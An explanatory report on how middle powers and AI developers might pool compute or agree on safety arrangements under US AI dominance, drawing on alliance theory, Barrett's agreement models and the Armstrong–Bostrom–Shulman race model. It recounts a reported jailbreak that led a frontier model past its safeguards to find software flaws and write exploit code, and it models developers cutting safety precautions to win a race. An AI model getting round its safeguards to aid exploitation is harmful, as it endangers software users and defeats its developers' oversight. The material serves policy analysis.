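# How states and AI developers can pool capabilities or safety arrangements when one power dominates

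## What does it mean for one power to dominate AI?

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from a small number of companies, most of them American and most of the rest Chinese. Training one requires running a very large number of specialised chips for weeks or months, which few companies or governments can afford. The finished system runs on similar chips in data centres, and customers reach it over the internet. So when a government, hospital or bank elsewhere in the world uses advanced AI, it usually relies on a system that a foreign company built and can switch off. Countries that rely on foreign AI can bargain with the leading power or try to build their own systems together. Their chances of succeeding at either depend on how large the lead is and what kind of control comes with it.

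The *dominant power*, or *leader*, is the state or developer far enough ahead to set the terms on which others get advanced AI. Among states, this is chiefly the United States today, together with its companies. The *challenger* is the leader's strongest rival, which among states is China. A *middle power* has substantial economic or technical strength but no company able to match the leading AI companies. Examples are Japan, South Korea, Canada, Britain and the larger members of the European Union. A *developer* is a company or public body that trains advanced AI models. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability reached at the time. *Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models.

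States and developers can cooperate over AI in two ways. *Pooling capabilities* means combining money, compute, staff or data to build or run AI systems jointly. A *safety arrangement* is an agreement to test, report on, limit or secure AI systems, whether or not the parties build anything together. The two differ most in who benefits. Five countries that train a model together can keep it from a sixth, or charge the sixth for using it. If the same five agree on tests that stop developers from releasing a model that helps criminals break into power grids, the sixth country's grid is also safer, even without that country joining the agreement or paying for it.

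### Three measures of the lead

The usual figures for compute come from a database of large chip clusters that the research group Epoch AI maintains. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance in the database and China had 15%. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives the European Union's share as 5%. The memo, in which some thirty researchers and policy specialists propose a joint AI programme for middle powers, also gives totals in equivalents of the H100, a standard Nvidia chip. The United States has 1,079,000, China 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 group of rich democracies 79,000 between them.

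Those numbers add up to about 1.4 million. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the annual AI Index, puts the world total at 17.1 million. Growth between the two counts explains some of the gap, but most of it must be hardware that the country database missed, so the 75% is an estimate from a sample.

A newer count from Epoch AI sorts chips by owner instead of location. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A Microsoft data centre in Europe counts as European by location but American by ownership. Ownership is probably the better guide to who controls the compute, for reasons that became clear in June 2026.

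The leader does not make everything it needs. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, which makes it a *chokepoint*, a supplier that others need and few can replace. Europe, Japan and South Korea provide much of the rest of the supply chain, including the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon and the fast memory that sits beside AI processors (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026).

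The size of the American lead over China in AI investment depends a good deal on what one counts. Brookings cites Stanford's estimate that private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, against a reported $12.4 billion in China. That is a ratio of 23 to 1, but the Chinese figure leaves out much of the money that the state directs. Abecassis and colleagues use estimates of AI infrastructure spending for the same year, which are over $300 billion for American companies and nearly $100 billion for China, a ratio closer to 3 to 1.

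The middle powers are far behind by any measure. Brookings expects the five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven large AI data centres. It offered up to €10 billion of public money and hoped to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. France's leading developer, Mistral, was reportedly seeking funds in June at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*.

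Capability is harder to measure, because an advantage in chips does not produce an equal advantage in what models can do. For example, Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B comes close to xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, mainly because its training data was selected more carefully. The United States and China still lead in simple counts of notable models. Using Epoch AI's list, South Korea's science ministry counted 59 from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea.

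Another approach is to measure the lead in months. The lag is the time that *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, take to match the best closed models. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues estimated it at about three months for some capabilities and more than six months for released open models in general. Both estimates are old for this field, though Brookings still described Chinese open-weight models as near the frontier in September 2026. A lag of that size hardly matters for drafting letters, but it could be decisive for finding software vulnerabilities before an attacker does. Abecassis and colleagues expect the lag to grow if security agencies start to block the release of open models that could serve as weapons.

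### Why control of access matters more than market share

These figures describe how much the leader has, but what it can do to others depends on how they get the model. The developer usually keeps the model on servers that it owns or rents. A ministry in Ottawa or Seoul sends a prompt and gets a reply but never holds a copy, so the developer can refuse the next prompt. The developer is also subject to some state's law, and whoever can give it a binding order can decide who uses the model, even if the servers are in a third country. If a country split its purchases evenly among three American developers, no firm would have more than a third of its market, but the US government could still cut off the country's entire supply.

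Open-weight models are a partial exception, since nobody can recall a copy already on a foreign server. But licences can restrict how people use it (Meta's Llama licence prohibits most military applications), and the copy still needs chips, whose supply American law can restrict. In 2025 the US government required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed itself. Its rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms build abroad with American technology. Brookings cites Noetra, a Japanese venture developing models for robots and factories, whose planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. That leaves a national project exposed to US government decisions.

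Abecassis and colleagues describe states without frontier models as choosing between dependency and weakness. A state that adopts foreign systems lets the supplier's side copy its data, degrade its service, withhold the best models or worsen the terms of trade, while one that abstains falls behind economically and militarily. They are arguing for a joint programme, so they have reason to make both alternatives look bad, and in practice a state can mix the two by using American models for most purposes and keeping an open-weight model in reserve. But the risk of a cut-off stopped being hypothetical seven months after they wrote.

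### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, a developer in San Francisco, released two versions of the same model. It released Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the general public. It limited Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, because that version could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

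Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government cited national security but gave no specifics. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

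The two sides disagree about what prompted the order. Both accounts begin with Amazon researchers reporting a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. According to the administration, as reported in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the stronger model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's later and much milder account, says the technique led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic also found that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same, though this was its own testing, presented in its own defence. The government published no evidence when it acted.

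The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Such a letter tells one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. But National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* noted that this was the first known American use of *export controls* (legal limits on giving foreigners access to goods, software or services) against a particular frontier model. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the letter cites a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations.

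Both are open to challenge. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia and China, but Lutnick's order also covered Canadians and Germans. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether a model's reply is an export at all. A user never sees the model's parameters or source code, and regulators have long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best answer is probably *distillation*, in which a rival trains a copy of a model on its answers to many questions, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The essay argues that this is a stretch, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar case against the order. None of these objections slowed the government down. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, later told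 a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that none needed to.

Access returned in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, all American by Anthropic's description, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June, eighteen days after the order, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and compute for government research. The settlement was in effect a safety arrangement between the leading state and one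 of its own developers, and no other state was a party to it.

Allies had been bystanders throughout. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but this earned Britain no claim on access, and British users lost the model with everyone else. Axios reported that the loss had set back allies' cyber defences. Two days after the order, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation", but that countries would be doing something wrong if they failed to "build out and diversify" (Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times, *Canada’s Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence*, 2026). The European Union spoke of a need for "technological sovereignty". AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) records the same call from politicians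 as different as Gabriel Attal in the French centre and Geert Wilders on the Dutch far right.

Their next steps were more modest. The European Union joined Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative, by the end of the month. The Commission's July tender for data centres carries out a plan from early 2025, and Brookings notes that its public funding has since shrunk.

The order also caused problems for Washington. It cut off American customers, and a separate Brookings commentary argues that the United States can hardly sell the world a complete American AI system while refusing its best models to every foreigner. These problems may partly explain why the controls lasted less than three weeks. The controls were not a one-off, since the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan,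 2026).

### Dominance among developers, and how long a lead lasts

Developers can dominate one another too. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from the five big American cloud companies, Epoch AI reports, and some of those companies train competing models. Amazon, whose researchers wrote the report that set off the controls in the June affair, had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and sells its models through its cloud service. Anthropic also had leverage, since it decided who could use Mythos 5, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all Glasswing partners. The balance may shift, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, according to Epoch AI, and both reportedly want to own more of it.

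States can also lose their leads. Germany, Japan and France were once leaders in high-performance computing, but by 2025 they had marginal roles in AI clusters, according to Epoch AI's data. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that kept its existing chips but added none would lose more than two-thirds of its share in a year.

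The United States will keep advancing, and Abecassis and colleagues think its lead could reinforce itself, as sales fund the next round of training and models speed up work on their successors. But they also cite Mistral and China's DeepSeek, which got fairly close to the frontier while spending less. The leader can apparently extend its hardware lead while rivals stay only months behind in model capability. A middle power deciding whether to build has to guess whether the hardware lead or the small capability gap will matter more by the time its own data centres open.

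## Why would weaker states combine, and what holds them together?

Most theory about how weaker states deal with a stronger one comes from the study of military alliances. A weaker state can *balance* by combining with others against the leader, *align* with the leader in return for benefits (usually called bandwagoning), or *hedge* by keeping ties with several sides. States that combine have to pay for what they do together, and each would prefer that the others pay. Economists have studied this problem in some detail, and how hard it is to solve depends heavily on whether outsiders also benefit.

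### Balancing and aligning

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the standard modern statement of the view that states balance against power. Waltz wrote that weaker states "flock to the weaker side; for it is the stronger side that threatens them" (quoted in Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation*, 1988). He added the condition that the coalition must be strong enough to deter its adversary.

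Walt argued that states balance against threats, which depend on a state's power, its distance, its ability to attack and what others believe about its intentions. He thought that power alone failed to explain some of the most important alliances of the twentieth century. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%, and the American lead in naval and air power was large. If states balanced against power alone, Western Europe should have leaned towards Moscow. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1, a far bigger coalition than a balance of power required. On Walt's account, they combined against Germany because it was more dangerous, even though it was weaker than the coalition.

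One of Walt's cases is Iran in 1946, when rebel governments held parts of the north and the Soviet Union was pressing for concessions. The prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, first tried conciliation. In October, with only vague American support, the shah ordered him to remove the pro-Soviet Tudeh party from the cabinet. The United States announced a sale of military equipment eleven days later. Walt takes this as evidence that a weak state will resist a dangerous neighbour even without firm guarantees, though he notes that several historians give much of the credit to private pressure from the American ambassador.

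The two theories make different predictions about AI. If states balance against power alone, the middle powers should be combining against the United States, perhaps with China. Walt's theory predicts that they will do so only if they come to fear Washington more than they fear anyone else. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 did not change the American share of the world's compute, but it gave allies a reason to reconsider American intentions.

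Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objects that both Waltz and Walt treat alignment as a way to stay safe. He argues that states balance to protect what they have, but usually align with a leader to gain something they want, so a state can align with a leader that does not threaten it. This fits a government that chooses an American AI supplier because the product is good.

The evidence on how well such inducements work is mixed. Schweller himself reports that Walt, using mostly Cold War cases from the Middle East, found little support for the idea that economic and military aid determined states' choice of allies. But a government that was refused aid by the United States in those years could often turn to the Soviet Union. Access to the best AI might be a stronger inducement if only one country can supply it, and a weaker one if open-weight models from China are nearly as good.

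A very large lead may also prevent balancing. William Wohlforth made this argument about American military power in "The Stability of a Unipolar World" (1999). A coalition would have to be enormous to match the United States, and its likely members mostly worry more about their neighbours than about a distant leader. So they don't combine, even if they would all like the leader to be weaker.

A dominant state can discourage weaker states from combining. An essay in Boston Review's *In the National Interest* (2005) recommended that the United States avoid giving other states reasons to build up their own power or join forces, and encourage them to rely on American help with regional problems. Defense Priorities (2024), an advocacy group that wants a more restrained American foreign policy, argues that pursuing primacy leads allies to spend less on their own defence and adversaries to unite.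 If the same holds for AI, the leader's allies will be slow to build alternatives, and the serious opposition will come from the challenger. Alliances could still shift suddenly. In a formal model by Wang (2025), states ally with or against a superpower depending on its wealth and strength, and near a tipping point a small economic change can upset the whole pattern of alliances.

### Why allies leave the bill to each other

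*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) is the classic account of who pays when states combine. It treats defence as a *public good*, a benefit that outsiders enjoy without paying. An army that deters an attack on one ally usually deters an attack on the next at little extra cost.

Their example has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Say that Big Atlantis on its own would buy ten units of defence and Little Atlantis four. Once they are allies, Little Atlantis already gets ten units free, which is more than it would have bought, so it buys none. If it bought four anyway, Big Atlantis would cut its own purchase to six. The only stable outcome is that Big Atlantis pays for everything. (The result is less extreme when one allows for the fact that free defence leaves Little Atlantis richer, and that it may spend some of the saving on more defence.)

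The allies also buy too little in total. If an eleventh unit costs 5 and is worth 4 to Big Atlantis and 2 to Little Atlantis, the pair would gain from buying it, but neither will buy it alone.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested this on the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). In 1964 the United States spent 9% of its national product on defence, West Germany 5.5%, Belgium 3.7% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across fourteen members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49. That is a moderate correlation in a small sample, and national defence budgets also paid for things unrelated to NATO. Portugal, one of the smallest economies, spent 7.7% while fighting an independence movement in Angola.

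A better test comes from NATO's shared depots and pipelines, where members negotiated the percentage each would pay of every addition. The correlation reversed to about −0.54, so smaller members devoted larger shares of their income to the shared facilities. Since these were the same countries in the same alliance, it is hard to explain the difference by some being more public-spirited than others. Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledge that part of the difference has another cause, because the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries.

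They concluded that lecturing small allies about fairness is useless, since paying little is in their interest. Splitting the cost of each addition, as with the pipelines, can help, as can merging the allies into a union that can require contributions. It also helps if members benefit individually from what they contribute. Sandler's (1993) survey *The Economic Theory of Alliances* describes a later "joint product" model in which the same military spending produces both shared and national benefits. A state that hosts a joint AI data centre gets jobs and engineers as well as its share of the output, so it has more reason to pay than a state that gets only the output.

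Allies also free ride less in an emergency. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American forces arrived in growing numbers. Governments might do the same if they saw an AI danger as equally urgent, but few have yet treated one that way.

### How many states will sign an agreement?

Olson and Zeckhauser take the alliance's membership as given. The economist Scott Barrett asked how many states would join an agreement if no court or police force could make them. His *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) gives a version of this problem simple enough to work through by hand.

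Suppose ten identical states can each take some action, such as enforcing safety tests on their developers. A state that acts gives up 3.5 units, and every state, including that one, gains 1. A state acting alone would give up 3.5 to gain 1, so it does nothing. If all ten act, each gains 10 and gives up 3.5, which leaves each of them 6.5 better off than if none had acted.

Now suppose that states choose whether to sign an agreement, and the signatories then do whatever is best for them as a group. The smallest group that will act is four, because each member then gets 4 and gives up 3.5, for a gain of 0.5. If only three sign, each would get 3 and give up 3.5, for a loss of 0.5, so they would choose not to act.

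An agreement with five members would not be stable. Each member would gain 1.5, but any one of them could leave and gain 4 without contributing, because the other four would still find it worthwhile to continue. In a group of four, nobody leaves, because the remaining three would stop contributing and the leaver would gain nothing instead of 0.5. The stable agreement therefore has four members gaining 0.5 each, while the six outsiders gain 4 each.

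Members are worse off than outsiders, so every state would rather stay out and let four others sign. If the states decide one after another, the first six refuse and the last four have to sign.

The number of members changes with the cost. These are the results for ten states when each contribution still gives everyone a benefit of 1:

| Cost of contributing | Stable number of members | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Total gain | Total gain if all ten contributed |
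|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | no outsiders | 5 | 5 |

All ten states join only in the last row, where they gain little from full cooperation. In the first row, where they would gain a great deal, two states join and the agreement achieves a fifth of what was possible. Barrett concludes more generally that such agreements can sustain full cooperation among many countries only when there is little to gain from it. He had already reached a similar result with different models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994).

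Barrett shows why the threat of later punishment often fails to prevent free riding, even among states that deal with each other for decades. Suppose all ten states cooperate, one cheats for a year, and the agreed penalty is that it must then contribute for a year while the other nine contribute nothing. During that year the nine get 1 each. If they forgave the cheat and went back to full cooperation, they would get 6.5 each, so they would be tempted to forgive, and the cheat knows it. In a world of only four states, the other three would get 1 each by punishing and only 0.5 by forgiving, so the threat is believable. With these numbers, cooperation is again limited to four states.

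The exact number depends on the model's assumptions. In a version published by the UN's FAO, states choose how much to contribute, each extra unit costs more than the last, and the stable group among ten countries has three members. That group achieves about an eighth of the available improvement. Other assumptions give stable groups of anywhere from no members to all of them. Barrett's states are also identical, unlike real ones, and the numbers in these models are invented. The reason for leaving still applies to real states. If an agreement will survive one departure, each member is better off being the one that departs.

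### What changes when outsiders can be shut out

The last example depended on outsiders getting the benefit without joining. Barrett says his model doesn't fit problems where members can exclude outsiders. A *club good* is a benefit that members can reserve for themselves, such as access to a jointly built AI model.

If outsiders get nothing and the other numbers stay the same, four members still gain 0.5 each, as before. A fifth state would gain 1.5 by joining and nothing by staying out, so it joins. A sixth would gain 2.5, and so on up to ten members, when each gains 6.5 and none wants to leave. The main difficulty is getting started, since three members would each lose 0.5. Four states have to commit at about the same time, or each will wait for the others.

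Size also protects the club against a *side deal*, a separate offer by the leader to draw one member away. In a club of four, the leader only has to offer one member slightly more than 0.5. The other three would then lose money by continuing, so a single deal ends the project. In a club of ten, the leader would have to offer the first member more than 6.5, and the other nine would carry on with 5.5 each. But if members begin to expect others to accept side deals, each has a reason to accept one early, before the club shrinks and membership becomes worthless.

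Pooled AI fits the arithmetic imperfectly. Two members cannot use the same chip at once, so a new member brings money but also takes up capacity. A club might therefore stop admitting states before all of them have joined. If the members release their model with open weights, outsiders get much of the benefit and the free-rider problem returns. The members also have to be willing to cut off a member that stops paying.

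Safety arrangements are harder to sustain, because a safer model also protects people in states that don't contribute. States can try to pair this public good with a club good, a benefit that only members receive. In the original example, a state that refuses to contribute saves 3.5 and loses only the 1 it would have gained from its own contribution. A penalty worth more than 2.5 would make contributing the better choice, even when all ten states are members. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade between its parties and outsiders, and Barrett credits this threat with deterring free riders. The problem was also easier than most, because every industrial country had reason to ban the chemicals even if no other country did.

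Members of an AI agreement could in principle withhold chips or model access from states that stay out. This only works if the members control something the outsiders need and are willing to lose the sales.

### Does cooperation need a leader?

In Barrett's example, no agreement is needed if one state gets a benefit of 4 from each contribution instead of 1. That state will contribute on its own, because contributing costs 3.5, and the other nine will each get a benefit of 1 for free. It would even pay others to contribute, since each contribution brings it 4 and another state needs a payment of at least 2.5 to cover the gap between its cost of 3.5 and its own benefit of 1.

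This is close to the idea behind hegemonic stability theory, that cooperation needs one state large enough to carry the cost for everybody. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep partly because no country stabilised the world economy. Britain was no longer able to keep markets open and lend in a crisis, and the United States was unwilling to.

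Others have doubted that cooperation requires the leader to stay dominant, or that it requires a single leader. Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), argued that international institutions can outlast the dominance of the state that created them, because they give members information about each other and make further agreements easier to reach. Duncan Snidal, in "The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory" (1985), argued that a small group of fairly large states can take the leader's place if each gains enough from joint effort, much like the four members in Barrett's example. A decline in the leader's power could increase cooperation, since the next-largest states can no longer leave everything to it. Snidal also pointed out that a state strong enough to provide a public good alone is strong enough to force others to contribute.

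The United States is large enough to be the leader that Kindleberger's argument requires, and it would benefit more than most countries from preventing an attack made with an American model. But a leader that provides safety also gets to define it, and the June 2026 settlement between Washington and Anthropic left other governments out. If Snidal's argument holds, a few middle powers might be able to act without the leader, provided they are important enough to make a difference.

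### Promises when power is shifting

Allies face two opposite fears, which Glenn Snyder described in "The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics" (1984). *Abandonment* is the fear that an ally will leave or fail to help. *Entrapment* is the fear of being pulled into an ally's conflict over something one doesn't care about. Reducing one tends to increase the other. A middle power that ties itself closely to American AI makes abandonment less likely, but it may then have to follow American restrictions on China that it would not have chosen. "Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks", by Christensen and Jack Snyder, discusses a similar pair of dangers, in which states get dragged into an ally's war or leave the fighting to others.

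A side that expects to become much stronger also faces a *commitment problem*, meaning that it cannot convince others it will keep a bargain that it will later have an interest in breaking. James Fearon used this in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) to explain how two states can fight even when both know that a peaceful deal would leave them better off. The declining state cannot trust the rising one to honour the deal after the balance of power changes, so it fights while it still can.

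The same reasoning applies to a coalition that considers giving up its own AI project in return for access to the leader's models. Suppose cooperation would produce 8 a year for two years, to be divided between them. Without a deal, the coalition gets 5 a year from its project and the leader gets 1. The leader promises the coalition 6 a year. But once the coalition has closed its project and lost its staff, its best alternative in the second year is worth only 1, so the leader has no reason to give it more than that. The coalition therefore expects 6 in the first year and 1 in the second, which is less than the 10 it would get on its own, and it refuses. Both sides end up worse off than under the promised deal, with a combined total of 12 instead of 16.

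Even if the leader compensated the coalition in advance by handing over the whole 8 in the first year, the coalition would get 8 plus 1, which is still less than 10. If the coalition's next-best option in the second year were worth 3 instead of 1, handing over 8 in advance would be enough. Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) shows that bargaining breaks down in this way when power shifts by more than the parties can compensate for in time. If power shifts slowly, the parties can make a series of smaller deals, but they may have little opportunity to do so if AI capabilities change as fast as their developers expect.

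The coalition can protect itself by continuing to fund part of its own project. The leader can also try to make its promise more believable. John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that leading states have sometimes limited their own power after major wars by joining institutions whose rules also apply to them. Weaker states then worry less about being dominated or abandoned, and the leader gets their consent without coercing them. The argument works best when the leader would lose something by leaving the institution. A promise of model access would offer little reassurance if the leader's commerce secretary could withdraw it by letter.

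Members of a coalition also cannot be sure that their partners will keep their promises. Shirkey and Savic (2017) devote a chapter to this commitment problem in balancing. In an AI project, the country that hosts the data centre could learn from its partners' engineers for three years and then decide it no longer needs the partners.

### Five conditions to test

Together, these arguments suggest five conditions under which cooperation among weaker states should last. The conditions come from theory and from models that leave out a lot, so they are best treated as predictions to check against real cases.

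1. Members gain more by staying than the leader offers any of them to leave. A coalition can pass this test for years and then fail it when the leader improves its offer. The offers that matter most go to members whose departure would make the project too expensive for the rest.

2. The group is small, or one member values the result enough to carry much of the cost. This matters most for safety arrangements and other public goods. A club that can exclude non-payers may do better with more members, though it still needs enough of them to start.

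3. Contributions are hard to withdraw. Money already spent on a shared plant is safer than a pledge for next year's budget. Equipment on one member's territory is a special case, because it is hard for the others to take back and easy for the host to keep.

4. Members can see whether the others comply. Barrett argues that an agreement able to stop states from leaving can also stop them from cheating, but he assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does. In his group of four, a member that secretly stopped paying would raise its gain from 0.5 to 3 and leave each of the other three with a loss. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, point out that most models of this kind simply ignore enforcement, and they study agreements whose members pay for an independent enforcer.

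5. The leader tolerates the arrangement or cannot punish it. Barrett's model has no outside power that can retaliate, but a real AI coalition faces one. A coalition that runs on American chips needs Washington's permission, even if its members trust each other completely. It would be in a stronger position if it controlled a chokepoint of its own, such as the machines needed to make those chips.

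## Does pooling make an AI race safer or more dangerous?

Even if a coalition of weaker states or developers stays together, it could make AI more dangerous for everyone, including its members. If it gets close to the leader, the leader may hurry and take fewer precautions. In several mathematical models of such races, the effect of a coalition depends mainly on who joins forces, how close they get to the leader, and how much each side minds losing.

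### A race in which precautions cost time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several developers racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a *capability*, which measures how fast it could build the AI without precautions. Each then picks a level of *safety* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that hits everyone.

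A developer's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 minus its *enmity* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. A developer with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while for one with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model has three settings, in which developers know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Today's race is probably closest to the third, because outsiders can test released models, although companies also have unreleased ones.

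In the public setting, the leader's choice of safety depends on the runner-up. Say the leader is ahead by a gap *Δ* and chooses safety *s*, and enmity is *e*. To overtake, the runner-up must choose safety just below *s* − *Δ*. That is also its chance of success, so overtaking gets it slightly less than *s* − *Δ*. Letting the leader win gets it (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore stay behind as long as

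(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *Δ*, or *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.

So the leader sets its safety at the gap divided by enmity, capped at 1. It would lose the race with any more safety than that, and take an unnecessary risk with any less. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

### Who merges with whom

Suppose three developers have capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so its safety is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The third developer makes no difference, because it can't match the leader's score of 0.6 even with no precautions. The table shows what happens if two of the three join forces.

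| | Highest capability | Next highest | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The two followers pool and reach 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The two followers pool and reach 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The leader absorbs the runner-up | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, because risk usually falls when there are fewer competitors. But every merger in the table leaves two competitors, and the chance of disaster ranges from 0% to 80%. They did not model how capable a merged group would be, so the 0.9 and 1.3 are assumptions. The last row also assumes that the leader gains no capability from the merger, though a gain would not change the result. (OpenAI once pledged to do roughly this voluntarily, by assisting a careful rival that came close to human-level AI first.)

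The race is most dangerous when a pooled project exactly matches the leader, because both sides then drop all precautions. The followers have to exceed 1.2 before the race is safer than it was without them. A coalition of middle powers is unlikely to do that, because it has so little compute.

But middle powers are currently behind the challenger. If pooling raises their capability from 0.5 to 0.7, they still trail the challenger at 0.8, and the leader's safety stays at 0.4. If they instead give their resources to the leader and raise it to 1.1, its safety rises to 0.6. If they help the challenger, safety falls. In this model, pooling among middle powers reduces safety only if it makes them strong enough to threaten the leader.

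Reducing the runner-up's enmity could make the race safer without any merger. The formula uses the runner-up's enmity because the runner-up decides whether to overtake. If the leader could convince the runner-up that the gains would be shared, and enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the leader's existing lead would be large enough for it to take full safety precautions. But the runner-up would have to believe the leader's promise, which is the commitment problem again.

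The top two could also agree on safety directly. If both had to choose a safety level of 1, the leader would still win. Its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the runner-up could cheat by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which would win it the race and a payoff of nearly 0.8. The agreement would need a way to detect such cheating.

Such an agreement may be easiest to reach before anyone knows who will be ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to calculate each firm's expected payoff at that stage. With two firms and enmity of 0.5, that payoff is three-quarters of the average safety level, so both gain from raising safety.

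### What competitors know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that more information can make the race more dangerous. Their model draws each developer's capability at random between zero and a maximum. With a higher maximum, skill matters more and skimping on safety matters less. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Developers | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
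|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

The race is safest when developers don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. When developers know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, so a reckless developer wins only if all of them are weak. When all capabilities are public, a reckless developer can win if the top two are close. In the last row, where skill matters a lot, two developers are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, so public information is more dangerous.

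In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck by including a number for how *decisive* a lead is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher has a 55% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and a 77% chance if it is 6. As decisiveness grows without limit, their result becomes the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, the gap divided by enmity. When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners, and both states take more care.

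This also changes the result about information. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration, which has high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above 6. Below that, it is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. They also consider races in which both the winner and the loser run dangerous tests. Both states then take less care, which is another case of free riding.

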